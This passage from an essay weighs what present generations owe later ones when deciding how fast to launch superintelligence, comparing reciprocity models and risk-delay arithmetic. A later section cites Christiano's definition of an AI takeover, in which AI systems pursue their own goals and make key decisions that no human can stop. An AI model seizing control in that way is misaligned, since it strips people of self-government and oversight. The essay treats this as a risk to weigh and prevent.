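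Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, which Häggström criticizes. Bostrom's argument therefore cannot show that delay is bad for later people. Most of them would lose little from it directly. A woman born in 2100, for example, will have the new medicine whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040. The people who would lose most are those already alive and those born during the delay, such as a child with a fatal disease in 2035.

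Delay could still hurt later people because other dangers would last longer. Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and waiting ten years for safety research would halve that. Suppose also that war, pandemics and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year until a successful AI removes them. Waiting would then add about 1 percentage point of risk and remove 5, raising humanity's chance of survival from 90 to about 94 percent. Later people would lose from the delay only if ten years of research left the AI risk above about 9.1 percent.

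The same delay is worse for someone alive today. If she has a one in forty chance of dying each year, she has a 22 percent chance of dying while she waits, and her chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 90 percent to 74. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

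The living have a personal reason to hurry that later people mostly don't share. This is a serious problem for the argument from past technological risks, in which haste is a gift to our successors. If we launch AI early to save our own lives, we keep much of the benefit and pass on extra danger, as the builders of the reactors did. Wanting to live is a good reason to hurry, and the sick and the old have a strong claim to a cure. But that reason competes with what we owe later people, and acting on it cannot count as repaying them.

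How much people lose from a delay also depends on how they use the time. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. At full speed, the model gives a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI over 18 months. With the delay, the chance falls to 8 percent if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

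### Extinction, loss of control and recoverable harm

Whether later people have a claim against us depends on what goes wrong. An AI takeover, for instance, could happen without extinction. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it.

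| Model | Extinction | Lasting loss of human control | Recoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending reciprocity | A claim for children who are born before it happens, none for people who never exist | A claim, unless greater wealth can make up for lost control | A claim, unless other benefits make up for the harm |
| Ascending reciprocity | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Double reciprocity | No claim that anyone could use | At most a right to pay smaller pensions | A right to pay smaller pensions to those who left a worse world |
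| Benefits from expecting successors | No claim, though the living have a reason to prevent widely expected extinction | A weak claim, if the loss would disrupt long-term projects | Almost no claim |
| A shared project of mutual respect | No claim for people who never exist, but a duty among the living | A strong claim | A claim if the harm damages the conditions for respect |

A child born next year could be killed if humanity went extinct in 2030, and she would have as strong a complaint as anyone. But people who would have been born in 2050 would never exist to complain, so under reciprocity, extinction counts as the deaths of everyone alive at the time and not as the loss of future generations. Under ascending reciprocity, that loss counts only as a missed repayment. The protected-benefit rule forbids adding to the risk, but mainly for the sake of the people who would be killed.

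Reciprocity has most to offer later people if humanity suffers a lasting loss of control to AI, because they would exist but lack something every earlier generation passed on. In Patel's interview, Christiano says humanity would find it hard to recover from such a loss. But Gosseries measures only the total value of the inheritance, and if AI systems kept everyone rich and healthy while making all the important decisions, later people might inherit more than we did. To say that they had been wronged, a defender of the descending model would have to treat self-government as something wealth cannot replace.

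Hartley's idea of a shared project of mutual respect, and Karnein's right to be free from undue influence, explain the wrong more directly. Earlier people would have made a decision that none of their successors could reverse. The descending model also has trouble after the first loss, because a generation that inherited no control over its own affairs would owe none to its successors under the maxim, and could not restore it even if it wanted to. A reserve could not protect our successors either, since an AI system that controlled everything else could presumably take that too.

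The models apply best to harm from which a society can recover. If somebody used AI to start an epidemic that killed a million people, the survivors could rebuild their hospitals and change the law. The descending model would require the generation responsible to leave enough to repair the damage, and developers could start now by paying into a fund that would outlast their companies. The fund could pay for an orphan's education, though it could not make up for her parents' deaths.
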